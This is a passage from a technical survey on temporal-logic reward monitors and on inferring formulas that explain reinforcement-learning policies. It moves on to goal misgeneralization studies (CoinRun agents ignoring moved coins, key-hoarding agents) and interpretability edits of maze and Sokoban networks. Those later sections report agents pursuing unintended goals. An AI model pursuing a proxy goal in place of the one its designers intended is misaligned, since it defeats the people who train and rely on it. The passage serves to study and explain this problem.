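Li and colleagues could calculate robustness only at the end of an episode, which gives a learning agent little guidance during the episode. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2026) instead calculate a reward at every step. They use a version of LTLf in which each proposition has a value between 0 and 1. Negation turns a value v into 1 − v, and the other operators use minimum and maximum as before.

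Their quantitative monitor is an automaton with registers that store numbers. For F a, a register holds the highest value of a so far, and for G b, the lowest value of b so far. At each step, the monitor multiplies the formula's current value by a weight chosen by the designer and gives the agent the result as a reward. If the agent violates a safety formula, it receives a fixed penalty for the rest of the episode. The monitor's size grows only linearly with the length of the formula.

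In the cart-pole task, for example, the cart has to reach position 2 and stay there while keeping its pole upright. The formulas are F G *reach_goal*, with weight 2, and G *balanced*, with weight 4. On a finite run, F G *reach_goal* takes the latest value of *reach_goal*, which is the cart's position divided by 2. The value of *balanced* falls from 1 to 0 as the pole tilts from upright to 0.209 radians. If the cart is at position 1 and the largest tilt so far is 0.1 radians, the reward is 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.52 ≈ 3.1. A Boolean monitor, which returns only true or false, would give no reward for being halfway to the goal.

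Unlike robustness, these values have no clear boundary at zero. A value of 0.5 for *reach_goal* means that the cart is halfway there, so by the Boolean definition it has not reached the goal.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared quantitative monitors with Boolean monitors and hand-written rewards in 12 environments. They measured task completion at the end of each episode with a separate score that the agent never saw. They averaged this score over all of training, so the results reflect how fast the agents learned as well as how good they became. The table shows six of the environments.

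| Environment | Hand-written reward | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Island Navigation | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Sokoban | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.2% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

The quantitative monitor did better than the Boolean one in 11 of the 12 environments, all except Frozen Lake. It did worse than the hand-written reward in nine. Its gains over Boolean monitors were often small in gridworlds, where the distance to a goal can mislead because it ignores obstacles.

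The large gain on Acrobot, in which the agent swings a two-part pendulum up to a target height, may be partly due to differences in the two monitors' formulas and weights, which Adalat and Belardinelli list in the extended version of their paper. Both monitors reward reaching the target height, but the quantitative monitor gives this a weight of 50 instead of 10. It also rewards upward speed, which the agent needs to reach the target.

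## Finding a formula that fits a neural policy

Choosing the candidate formula that the most recorded runs satisfy is a poor way to describe a trained policy, because the constant "true" would always have the highest count. Other top-scoring formulas would be what Yuasa and colleagues call "catch-all" explanations, such as formulas that join all the propositions with "or". If the delivery robot's battery is not low at the start, F(delivered ∨ docked ∨ ¬low) is true of every run, even if the robot never moves.

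Researchers therefore need a measure of fit on which such formulas don't automatically score well. They have compared the agent's runs with those of other agents, calculated how far the agent's behavior departs from each formula, and trained a new policy to satisfy each candidate formula to see whether it acts like the target policy.

### Separating the agent's runs from others

The standard problem is to find the smallest formula that is true of every run in a set P of positive runs and false of every run in a set N of negative ones, where size is the number of symbols. Without the size requirement the problem would be easy, because a formula can describe each positive run step by step and join the descriptions with "or". That formula would separate P from N but would be false of almost any new run.

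Neider and Gavran (2018) find a smallest formula with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of yes-or-no variables that satisfy a set of constraints. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) describes the encoding, in which the unknown formula is a tree with n nodes and the variables specify which proposition or operator each node carries. Some constraints ensure that the tree is a grammatical formula, and others ensure that the formula is true of the positive runs and false of the negative ones. If there is no solution with n nodes, the search continues with n + 1. Neider and Gavran also have a faster method, which learns small formulas and combines them in a decision tree.

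The result depends heavily on the negative runs. Each row of the table uses the delivery robot's original run as the only positive run, with a different negative run.

| Negative run | A smallest separating formula | Size |
|---|---|---|
| the same, but the parcel never arrives | F delivered | 2 |
| the same, but with a hazard at step 4 | G ¬hazard | 3 |
| the same, but with steps 3 and 5 exchanged | G F delivered | 3 |

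In the last row, the robot delivers before it docks. A person would probably describe the difference as (¬delivered) U docked, which has size 4. G F delivered is shorter and, on a finite run, means only that *delivered* holds at the last step. Adding a negative run in which the robot delivers, docks and delivers again would rule out G F delivered, but the experimenter would first have to think of such a run.

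The problem is NP-complete even for restricted parts of the logic, so researchers do not expect any method to be fast on all inputs. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool called BOLT that handles temporal and Boolean operators separately. It first lists formulas in order of size, up to size 8. For each formula and run, it stores a row of bits marking where the formula is true, so it can evaluate a larger formula with a few operations on the rows of its parts. When two formulas have identical rows on every run, BOLT keeps only one.

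If no formula up to size 8 separates the positive runs from the negative ones, BOLT stops adding temporal operators and combines the formulas it already has using "and" and "or". Suppose φ₁ is true of some positive runs and no negative ones, while φ₂ and φ₃ are both true of the remaining positive runs but never of the same negative run. Then φ₁ ∨ (φ₂ ∧ φ₃) separates the runs. BOLT keeps only the most promising combinations of each size. If this fails, it splits the runs into smaller groups, solves each group and combines the results. BOLT finds a separating formula whenever one can be built from the stored formulas, but it may not find the smallest.

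Bathie and colleagues compared BOLT with Scarlet, the tool from *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (2021). With a limit of 60 seconds per task, BOLT solved 14,374 of 15,595 tasks and Scarlet solved 11,468. The largest gap was on a set of 500 tasks with one positive run and many negative runs that differ from it in a few bits. BOLT solved 304 of these and Scarlet solved 3. In one respect, most of the benchmark tasks are easier than explaining a neural policy, because their runs come from known formulas, while there may be no such formula for a policy's runs.

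Recorded runs may also contain errors. If a sensor wrongly reports a hazard at one step, the run violates G ¬hazard even if the robot avoided every hazard. Fahim and colleagues replace each recorded run with the group of all runs that differ from it in at most k truth values. The learned formula must then fit at least one run in each group, except in a permitted share of groups. A run with six steps and four propositions has 24 truth values, so its group contains 25 runs for k = 1 and 301 for k = 2. In their tests, this method recovered formulas closer to the true ones than existing methods did. However, it also tolerates real lapses, so with k = 1, G ¬hazard fits a robot that enters a danger zone for one step in every episode.

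### Scoring formulas against a random agent

An agent that chooses its actions at random is a convenient source of negative runs. *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* uses one to explain agents in the strategy game StarCraft II. If a formula is true in a share p of the agent's runs and a share q of the random agent's, its score is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

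when p is at least q, and zero otherwise. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A formula that is true equally often for both agents scores zero, which removes "true" and other formulas that hold whatever the agent does.

In the gridworld with the pit, the mat and the vault, G ¬pit scores about 2.30, G ¬mat about 0.14 and G ¬vault 0. The ranking is sensible, but G ¬mat gets a positive score even though the agent does not try to avoid the mat.

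The StarCraft agents had to destroy an enemy command centre. The researchers recorded 1,000 episodes each from a hand-written expert, a trained neural policy and a random agent, and described every step with 51 features, such as "the centre has defenders". They grouped similar runs of the expert and the neural policy into clusters so that each cluster could have its own formulas. Searching all combinations of features would have taken too long, so they filled in two templates. One describes an action that follows a condition, and the other describes an action that continues until the agent reaches a goal.

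They also had to relax "always", because an agent that performs an action at 95% of steps violates G(action). Their soft version requires the action at only a chosen minimum share of steps, between 70% and 100%. The condition-action template then means that the condition holds at some point and that, from the next step, the agent performs the action for at least that share of a chosen period.

The expert's rules were known, so the inferred formulas could be checked against them. One rule was to attack the command centre directly if the way was clear and the centre was undefended. In the cluster where the way was clear, the inferred formulas included attacking the centre when it was undefended. The neural policy's formulas could not be checked this way, and its clusters were uneven, with 535 runs in one and two in another. It also played much worse than the expert, destroying the centre in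 13% of its episodes compared with the expert's 52%. The random agent destroyed it in 4%. By the formula above, "eventually the centre is destroyed" scores about 1.00 for the expert and 0.07 for the neural policy.

### Separating policies by probability

In a random environment, good and bad policies can produce some of the same runs, and no formula can separate identical runs. Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, therefore separate the policies themselves. Their tool, PriTL, takes a set of good policies and a set of bad ones. Each policy is represented as a Markov chain, which combines the policy with its environment and gives the probability of every step.

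PriTL lists formulas in order of size and calculates each one's satisfaction probability for every chain. Suppose every good policy satisfies φ with probability at least 0.92 and every bad one with probability at most 0.60. The gap exceeds the required 0.05, so PriTL returns "φ has a probability above 0.76", with the threshold halfway between the two values. If no single formula works, it tries combinations such as "φ has a probability above 0.5 and ψ above 0.99".

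Roy and colleagues tested PriTL on an 8 × 8 frozen lake, where the agent often slips sideways. The lake has two campsites, a and b, and several holes, h. They trained ten good policies on a correct task and ten bad ones on less demanding or different tasks.

| Task of the good policies | Tasks of the bad policies | Learned formula |
|---|---|---|
| F a ∧ G ¬h | F a | G ¬h, above 0.76 |
| F a ∧ G ¬h | F a, or G ¬h | ¬h U a, above 0.76 |
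| F a ∧ F b ∧ G ¬h | F a ∧ G ¬h, or F b ∧ G ¬h | F a above 0.5, and F b above 0.99 |

The good policies in the first two rows have the same task, but the learned formulas differ because the bad policies differ. The first row's formula omits reaching a because the bad policies also do that, and the third row's omits the holes because all the policies learned to avoid them. Each formula describes only how the good policies differ from the bad ones, so reading it as a full description of the good policies would miss whatever the two groups have in common.

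The learned formula can also omit the order of events. In another test, Roy and colleagues compared good and poor policies for the task F(a ∧ F b). With ten chains, PriTL returned only that F b had a probability above 0.97. With larger samples, it added that F a had a probability above 0.94, but it never included the requirement that a come first.

When PriTL compared two versions of a secret-sharing protocol, it found no formula once the parties shared more than five secrets. Because the search is exhaustive, Roy and colleagues conclude that no single probabilistic formula within their limits on size and nesting could tell the versions apart. The search took 24 seconds for the last row of the table, but PriTL needs a list of every state and transition probability. The chains in each frozen-lake comparison had only about a thousand to three thousand states in total, whereas the states of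 a car-parking policy with 19 continuous inputs can't be listed.

### The cost of violating a formula

Counting runs treats one lapse like a hundred. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, instead measure how much of a run someone would have to delete to make a formula true. Their violation cost is the smallest number of steps to skip, with later steps discounted:

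Viol(τ) = min Σ γᵗ

The sum is over the skipped steps t, and the minimum is over all sets of steps whose removal makes the run τ satisfy the formula. Without discounting, the measure for G ¬hazard is 1 for a run with one hazardous step and 3 for a run with three. Deleting steps can remove a hazard but can't add a delivery, so the measure suits maintained conditions better than achievement goals. In their experiments, Kasenberg and Scheutz searched only for formulas that begin with G.

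A formula's fit is its cost for the demonstrated behaviour minus its expected cost for a random policy, so lower is better. The formula "true" has zero cost for both, so it scores zero. A genetic algorithm searches for formulas that are short and fit well. It keeps a formula only if no other formula in the same run is better on one criterion without being worse on the other.

Kasenberg and Scheutz calculate the cost in two ways. The state-based cost uses only the states the agent visited. The action-based cost uses the agent's recorded actions to build a policy and calculates that policy's expected cost. The difference matters when an agent tries something that rarely works. In their first test, the action *try* leads to a good state with probability 0.01 and otherwise to a bad one, while *notry* always leads to the bad state. An agent with the specification G good chose *try* every time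 and reached the good state once in three runs of ten moves.

The state-based search returned G good in two of 20 attempts. In the other 18 it returned G false, a formula that no run can satisfy but that scored almost the same. The action-based search returned G good in all 20 attempts, because *try* was the agent's best available action for that formula. But G good was just the shortest of several results, and G(good ∨ X good) fitted about twice as well, with a score of −0.94 against −0.46. Choosing the best fit regardless of length would therefore have given the wrong formula.

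The second test used a vacuum robot that has to recharge its battery. The search never recovered the robot's specification, G((X vacuum) U roomClean), in 20 attempts with either cost function. Every attempt returned G roomClean and G F roomClean. The room still contained dirt when each demonstration ended, so the recorded steps never satisfied roomClean. G roomClean still fitted well because the robot left less dirt than it would have by acting randomly.

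Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the shorter formulas may describe the robot better than its actual specification, since they lead to the same runs. G F roomClean even scored better than the specification. When two formulas lead to the same runs, the runs alone give no reason to prefer the longer one. The method also needs a model of the environment and scales badly. With only 77 states and five actions, the action-based search took about nine hours on average.

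### Training a policy for each candidate

Yuasa and colleagues assume access to the target policy, so they can get its action probabilities in any state, including states absent from its recorded runs. They train a policy on each candidate formula and compare its action probabilities with the target's. A policy trained on a catch-all formula, one that almost any run satisfies, is unlikely to act like the target, even though the target's runs satisfy the formula.

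All candidates have the form F(φ_F) ∧ G(φ_G), with up to two clauses in each part. One option is to put "or" inside the clauses and "and" between them (conjunctive normal form), and the other is the reverse (disjunctive normal form). For N propositions, a row of 3N + 2 bits describes the formula:

- N bits specify whether each proposition has a "not" in front.
- N bits assign each proposition to φ_F or φ_G, and neither part may be empty.
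- N bits assign each proposition to the first or second clause of its part.
- Two bits choose the form of φ_F and of φ_G.

For example, if the parking propositions are ordered *goal*, *near other*, *near wall*, the bits 011 011 001 00 encode F goal ∧ G(¬near other ∧ ¬near wall). The first group negates the last two propositions, the second puts them in φ_G, the third gives each its own clause, and the last two bits put "and" between clauses. Changing the final bit to 1 turns the constraint into ¬near other ∨ ¬near wall.

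Every proposition appears exactly once, so the encoding cannot leave out an irrelevant one. With three propositions there are 8 ways to place "not" and 6 ways to divide the propositions between the two parts. One part then has a single proposition, and the other has two, joined by "and" or "or". This gives 8 × 6 × 2 = 96 different formulas.

Two formulas are neighbours if their rows differ in one bit. The search starts with a random formula and repeats these steps up to ten times:

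1. For each neighbour, build the automaton and train a policy with a reward based on the automaton and on robustness.
2. Run the trained policy for 200 episodes and discard the formula if the average return is not above 0.05. This return filter removes formulas that are impossible to satisfy in the environment.
3. Compare the remaining policies with the target, and move to the formula whose policy is closest.
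4. If no neighbour is better than the current formula, change the last two bits of each neighbour and test the results (the expansion step).
5. If that fails too, test the neighbours of up to three of the best neighbours, even though they scored worse than the current formula (the extension step). Stop if none improves on it.

The whole search starts again from several random formulas, and the final explanation is the best formula from all the searches.

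The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, this time between action probabilities. In state s, the divergence of the candidate's policy π_φ from the target π_tar is

D(s) = Σₐ π_φ(a | s) ln(π_φ(a | s) / π_tar(a | s))

D(s) is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability. A formula's score is a weighted average of D(s) over randomly sampled states, excluding those where the automaton is in a trap. Each state's weight is proportional to 1 − H(s)/H_max, where H(s) is the entropy of the target policy's action probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and H_max is the highest possible entropy. States where the target strongly prefers one action therefore count most.

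Suppose there are two sampled states and two actions, and the first state gets all the weight. The target chooses left with probability 0.9 in the first state and 0.5 in the second. A candidate policy that chooses left with probability 0.9 in the first state and 0.1 in the second has a score of zero, because the disagreement in the second state doesn't count. A candidate that chooses left with probability 0.5 in both states matches the target in the second state but has a score of about 0.51.

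Several policies can satisfy a formula equally well and still act differently, so Yuasa and colleagues trained three policies per formula for capture the flag and parking. Their text describes selecting the policy with the highest entropy, but their pseudocode selects the one closest to the target. They trained only one policy per formula for robot navigation.

### How often the search found the right formula

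To test the method, Yuasa and colleagues first trained target policies on known formulas from the same class. The table shows how many searches returned the known formula and compares this with random sampling. The known formula had the best score in each environment, so any search that tested it would return it. A search that tested the same share of formulas at random would therefore succeed with a probability equal to that share.

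| Environment | Candidates | Successful searches | Average share tested | Successes expected from random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | 640 | 2 of 10 | 8% | 0.8 |
| Parking | 96 | 3 of 8 | 33% | 2.7 |
| Robot navigation | 96 | 6 of 8 | 26% | 2.1 |

The paper's text reports eight successes for navigation, but its results table shows six. The other two searches ended at F ¬vase ∧ G(goal ∨ ¬hazard). The local search clearly beat random sampling in navigation. In parking it did about as well as random sampling, and two successes in capture the flag are too few to show much. Restarting helps in all three tasks, since only one search has to succeed. If each capture-the-flag search had a 20% chance of success, all ten would fail about 11% of the time.

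Yuasa and colleagues also removed the expansion step, the extension step and the state weights, one at a time. None of the reduced versions found the known formula. The researchers do not say how many searches they ran for this comparison, so it is hard to tell how much each part contributes.

The wrong formulas show how well the score tracks meaning. In capture the flag, the known formula had a divergence of 8.00 × 10⁻⁸. The next best search result, at 1.46 × 10⁻⁷, was

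F(¬in blue territory) ∧ G((¬near red ∧ at red flag) ∨ ¬red at blue flag)

which requires the player to leave blue territory at some point but not to capture the flag. Third, at 7.42 × 10⁻⁷, was

F(at red flag) ∧ G((¬in blue territory ∧ ¬red at blue flag) ∨ ¬near red)

Yuasa and colleagues describe this formula as the second best and close to the known one. Its task is similar, but its constraint allows the player to be near the red agent only outside blue territory, which is the opposite of the rule used in training. The worst result had a divergence of 8.52 × 10⁻⁵, over a hundred times higher than this formula's, so a formula can score comparatively well even when an important part is reversed.

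In the parking task, the best wrong formula was F(near other) ∧ G(¬goal ∨ ¬near wall), with a score of 4.61 × 10⁻⁴. Yuasa and colleagues interpret it as describing episodes in which the car hits the other vehicle and never reaches its parking space. Counting collisions in the target policy's runs would test this interpretation. The score shows only that a policy trained to approach the other vehicle came closer to the target policy than policies trained on the other formulas along that search path.

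These tests favour the method because the target and candidate policies came from the same learning algorithm and the same kind of reward, and the known formula was always among the candidates. In parking and navigation, the policy trained on that formula matched the target so closely that the reported divergence is 0.00. People who need an explanation usually have a policy trained on a different kind of reward.

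### A policy trained on an ordinary reward

Yuasa and colleagues tried one such policy. They trained the navigation robot on a reward based on its distance to the goal and whether it reached the goal or a hazard. The reward did not penalise touching the vase. The trained robot reached the goal in around 60% of episodes and occasionally hit the vase. The eight searches ended at three different formulas.

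| Formula | Divergence | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| F(goal ∨ ¬vase) ∧ G ¬hazard | 3.0501 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| F ¬goal ∧ G(¬hazard ∨ ¬vase) | 3.0504 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 |
| F(goal ∨ hazard) ∧ G ¬vase | 3.0508 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 |

Yuasa and colleagues consider the first formula reasonable. They expected the constraint because the robot had learned to avoid hazards. They attribute the odd task to the robot's failures to reach the goal, its occasional contact with the vase, and the rule that every proposition must appear somewhere.

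The task part of this formula, however, provides almost no information. If the robot starts outside the vase, ¬vase is true at step 0, which satisfies F(goal ∨ ¬vase). The first formula then reduces to G ¬hazard.

The second formula has the same problem. If the robot starts away from the goal, F ¬goal is true at step 0. The constraint, G(¬hazard ∨ ¬vase), forbids only being in a hazard and at the vase at the same step. The robot counts as in a hazard when it is within 0.2 of one, and as at the vase when it is within 0.1 of it, so no run can violate the constraint if the vase is more than 0.3 from every hazard. Every run of every policy would then satisfy the whole formula. The comparison of policies was meant to exclude such formulas, and the return filter doesn't remove them because it is designed to remove formulas that are too hard to satisfy.

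The divergences of the first two formulas differ by about one part in ten thousand. With only one trained policy per formula, there is no estimate of how much the score varies across random seeds. Retraining could easily reverse a difference this small, so the ranking is weak evidence for "never enters a hazard" over a formula that may exclude nothing.

The third formula makes the tie harder to explain as two descriptions of the same behaviour. It allows the robot to complete its task by entering a hazard and forbids it to touch the vase, although the training reward did not penalise touching the vase or, presumably, avoiding hazards. Its divergence is still only about 0.02% above the best. Policies trained on the three formulas may have acted almost identically in the sampled states, or they may have differed from the target in different ways that happened to give nearly equal averages.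 In the first case, the formulas had little influence on the trained policies, and the score mostly reflects something the policies share, such as their training method.

The size of the divergence also suggests a poor fit. The best explanation of the reward-trained robot has a divergence of 3.05 × 10⁻⁴. For the robot trained on a known formula, the wrong formula F ¬vase ∧ G(goal ∨ ¬hazard) had a lower divergence, 2.64 × 10⁻⁴. The comparison is rough because the two robots have different action probabilities and state weights, but nothing in the results shows that 3.05 × 10⁻⁴ is a close fit.

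Several further measurements would help explain the tie. Training policies on each of the three formulas with several random seeds would show whether the differences exceed the noise. Measuring the divergence between the three candidate policies would show whether they are effectively the same. Counting how often the target policy and a random policy satisfy each formula would show which parts of the formulas hold for both.

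Most people would describe this robot as F goal ∧ G ¬hazard, but the search could not choose that formula because it omits the vase. The nearest candidate is F(goal ∧ ¬vase) ∧ G ¬hazard, which requires the robot to reach the goal while clear of the vase. This candidate differs from the winning formula by one bit, so the search should have tested it before stopping. Either its policy was further from the target than the winning formula's policy, or the return filter discarded it.

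Yuasa and colleagues list several limits of their method. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of propositions, and each candidate tested needs its own training. Ten propositions would give rows of 32 bits, or over four billion possible rows before removing invalid ones and duplicates. People have to choose the propositions and interpret the resulting formulas. The method also assumes that the target policy is nearly optimal and doesn't change over time. A robot that misses its goal in around 40% of episodes may not have a nearly optimal policy. If so, a policy trained to satisfy a formula well would differ from the robot's policy even if the formula described the right task.

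## Whether a fitting formula states what the agent aims at

Yuasa and colleagues want their formulas to explain a policy's objectives as well as the conditions it maintains, and they assume that the policy tries to achieve the part inside F. The argument from a formula that fits to a formula that states an aim has three premises:

1. The policy's runs satisfy φ.
2. φ is not vacuous.
3. φ fits the policy better than its rivals do.

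The conclusion is that φ is the agent's objective.

The first premise supports very little on its own, because every run satisfies infinitely many formulas. The delivery robot's run satisfies F delivered, F docked and F low, but nobody would call a low battery its goal. The second premise rules out formulas that hold whatever the agent does, but not incidental invariants such as G ¬mat. The third covers only the rival formulas that someone tested, and the scores may be almost equal, as with the navigation robot trained on an ordinary reward.

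Even when all three premises are true, the conclusion also assumes that the formula would keep fitting if the surroundings changed. An agent that aims at a coin should go to the coin wherever it lies, so a formula that states this aim should fit in new environments too. Good fit in the environments where researchers recorded the runs doesn't guarantee this.

### CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) used it to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin, which also ended the episode. The layout varied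 between levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

In these levels, *F coin* and *F end* are true of the same runs. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still crossed the levels competently but generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy that only moved or jumped to the right got the coin in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way, so the trained agent's result need not mean that it aims at the coin and often fails. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They also show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with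 the coin in view behind it.

Other aims could also explain behavior that fits *F end*. Each training level ends at a wall, which is also the furthest point to the right, so the agent might be aiming for the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The table shows what an agent with each aim would do.

| Aim | Coin at the end | Coin elsewhere | Wall that lets the agent through |
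|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | goes to the end | goes to the coin | goes to the coin |
| Get to the wall | goes to the end | goes to the end | stops at the wall |
| Move right | goes to the end | goes to the end | passes through |
| Observed | goes to the end | usually goes to the end | passes through in all 114 cases |

*F G wall* separates the last two aims, but *F wall* would not have, because an agent that passes through the wall has also reached it.

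### Propositions that coincide in training

The problem in CoinRun arises whenever two propositions p and q have the same truth value at every step of every recorded run. Replacing p with q in a formula then never changes the formula's truth value on those runs, because the truth of a compound formula depends only on the truth of its parts at each step. Any score based on those truth values is therefore the same for both formulas, whether it counts satisfied runs, compares them with a random agent's runs in the same levels or measures how badly they violate the formula. Preferring the shorter formula doesn't help in CoinRun either, since *F coin* and *F end* are equally long.

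Training a policy for each candidate formula, as Yuasa and colleagues do, could favour the wrong formula. The CoinRun agent is a policy trained to make *F coin* true. A second agent trained on *F coin* in the same levels would probably also run past a moved coin, since Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour across several random seeds. The two policies would then match closely even in levels with moved coins, so *F coin* would score well as an explanation even though the agent ignores coins.

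Langosco and colleagues connect this problem with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. They cite Amin and Singh (2016), who distinguish two reasons why the true reward can be impossible to identify. First, some changes to the reward function, such as doubling every reward, do not change which policies are best. Second, two reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal in every observed situation but different behaviour optimal elsewhere. *F coin* and *F end* are an example of the second kind, and observing the agent in new situations can distinguish them.

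### Which goal an agent learns

When several goals fit the training levels equally well, something other than the reward determines which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, however, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more in their mazes. There is evidently no simple rule for choosing among formulas that fit equally well.

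The two goals need not match exactly in training. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent uses keys to open chests and earns a reward only for opening them. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, as if collecting keys were itself a goal.

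Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. The choices were fairly coherent, in that a single score for each object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of pairs left out of the fitting. Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. A formula fitted only to runs from the second stage would not capture these preferences.

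Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history alone. It simulates how a few variables, such as the value of a shape or a colour, change during training, and it remains accurate for kinds of training that were not in the data used to fit it. An explanation can therefore use how an agent was trained as well as its runs.

Changing the training can also prevent the error. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level learned to find coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) changes the training objective. Regret is the gap between an agent's reward and the best possible reward, and the proposed method trains agents on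 the environments where this gap is large. In theory, an agent that nearly minimizes its worst-case regret cannot misgeneralize in this way, whereas one that nearly maximizes its average reward can. In gridworld tests, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on random environments, but they did not always find the policy that the theory requires.

### What better experiments can establish

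Varying the training levels produces a different agent, so to explain an existing agent, researchers have to vary the levels in which they fit the formula. If they included levels with moved coins, *F end* would clearly fit better than *F coin*. The result would hold across a wider range of situations, but it would still not distinguish between propositions that coincide throughout that range. For example, if all the levels have solid walls, adding more of them can't show whether the CoinRun agent aims at the wall or moves right.

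Researchers can work more efficiently by looking for situations in which the leading candidates disagree, such as the wall that lets the agent through. Armstrong and colleagues partly automated this search. Their algorithm compared training data with unlabelled images from new levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at one image for each. An agent trained further on the chosen reward got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. This corrected the agent rather than explaining the original one, but researchers could use the same kind of image to find where to test two formulas.

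Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, a result they credit to Amin and Singh. The observer must see the full state and be able to design new environments, and the agent must act optimally in all of them. Few trained agents do. If an agent fails to reach a coin that has been moved, it may be aiming at something else, or it may be aiming at the coin but unable to reach it. Experiments can therefore rule out a rival hypothesis about the goal only if someone has thought of it and the agent is competent in the new environments.

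Researchers can also make a weaker claim, such as "in levels with the coin at the right-hand end, this policy usually reaches the coin". The CoinRun results do not refute this claim, and it is enough for someone who will use the policy only in such levels. But it gives no reason to expect the agent to go to the coin when the coin is somewhere else.

### Editing a maze-solving network

Another way to separate two propositions is to change how the network represents one of them. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did this with a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes towards the top-right corner.

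The network processes an image of the maze in layers, and each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations. In one layer, these form 128 grids, or channels, whose positions correspond to places in the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in which high activations mark the cheese's location. When they set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value, the agent often went to the corresponding place and ignored the cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner.

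They also replaced the activations in all 11 channels with those from other mazes, and checked whether this changed the agent's most likely move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. It did in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

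These results support *F cheese* because moving the internal marker would not redirect an agent that reached the cheese only because it lay on the way to the corner. Successful runs cannot rule out that explanation. Failed edits would be weaker evidence against the formula, though. Moving the real cheese steered the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels did, so the network must also track cheese in other ways.

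It is also unclear whether an edit changes a goal or only the agent's information. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the agent's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the vector controlled how strongly the agent pursued cheese, adding it should have made the agent more likely to head there. Subtracting it often had the same effect as removing the cheese from view, which could leave the agent's goal unchanged.

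CoinRun illustrates the risk of inferring an agent's aim from only one of its components. The training algorithm used there has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest near the end wall and that showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference to them. This is evidence against *F coin*, but someone who relied on the critic alone would conclude that the agent aims at the wall, even though the actor goes straight through it.

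### Reading plans in Sokoban agents

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game without being given a model of its rules. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from activations, to predict the direction in which the agent would next enter each square or push a box off it. The predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had extra time before moving.

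To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route and edited the activations to favour the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent took the long route and still solved the level. Edits to the agent's own route succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for edits based on random probes. Edits to a box's route succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random probes. In the successful cases, the plan changed but *F solved* remained true, which suggests the route was a means to solving the puzzle.

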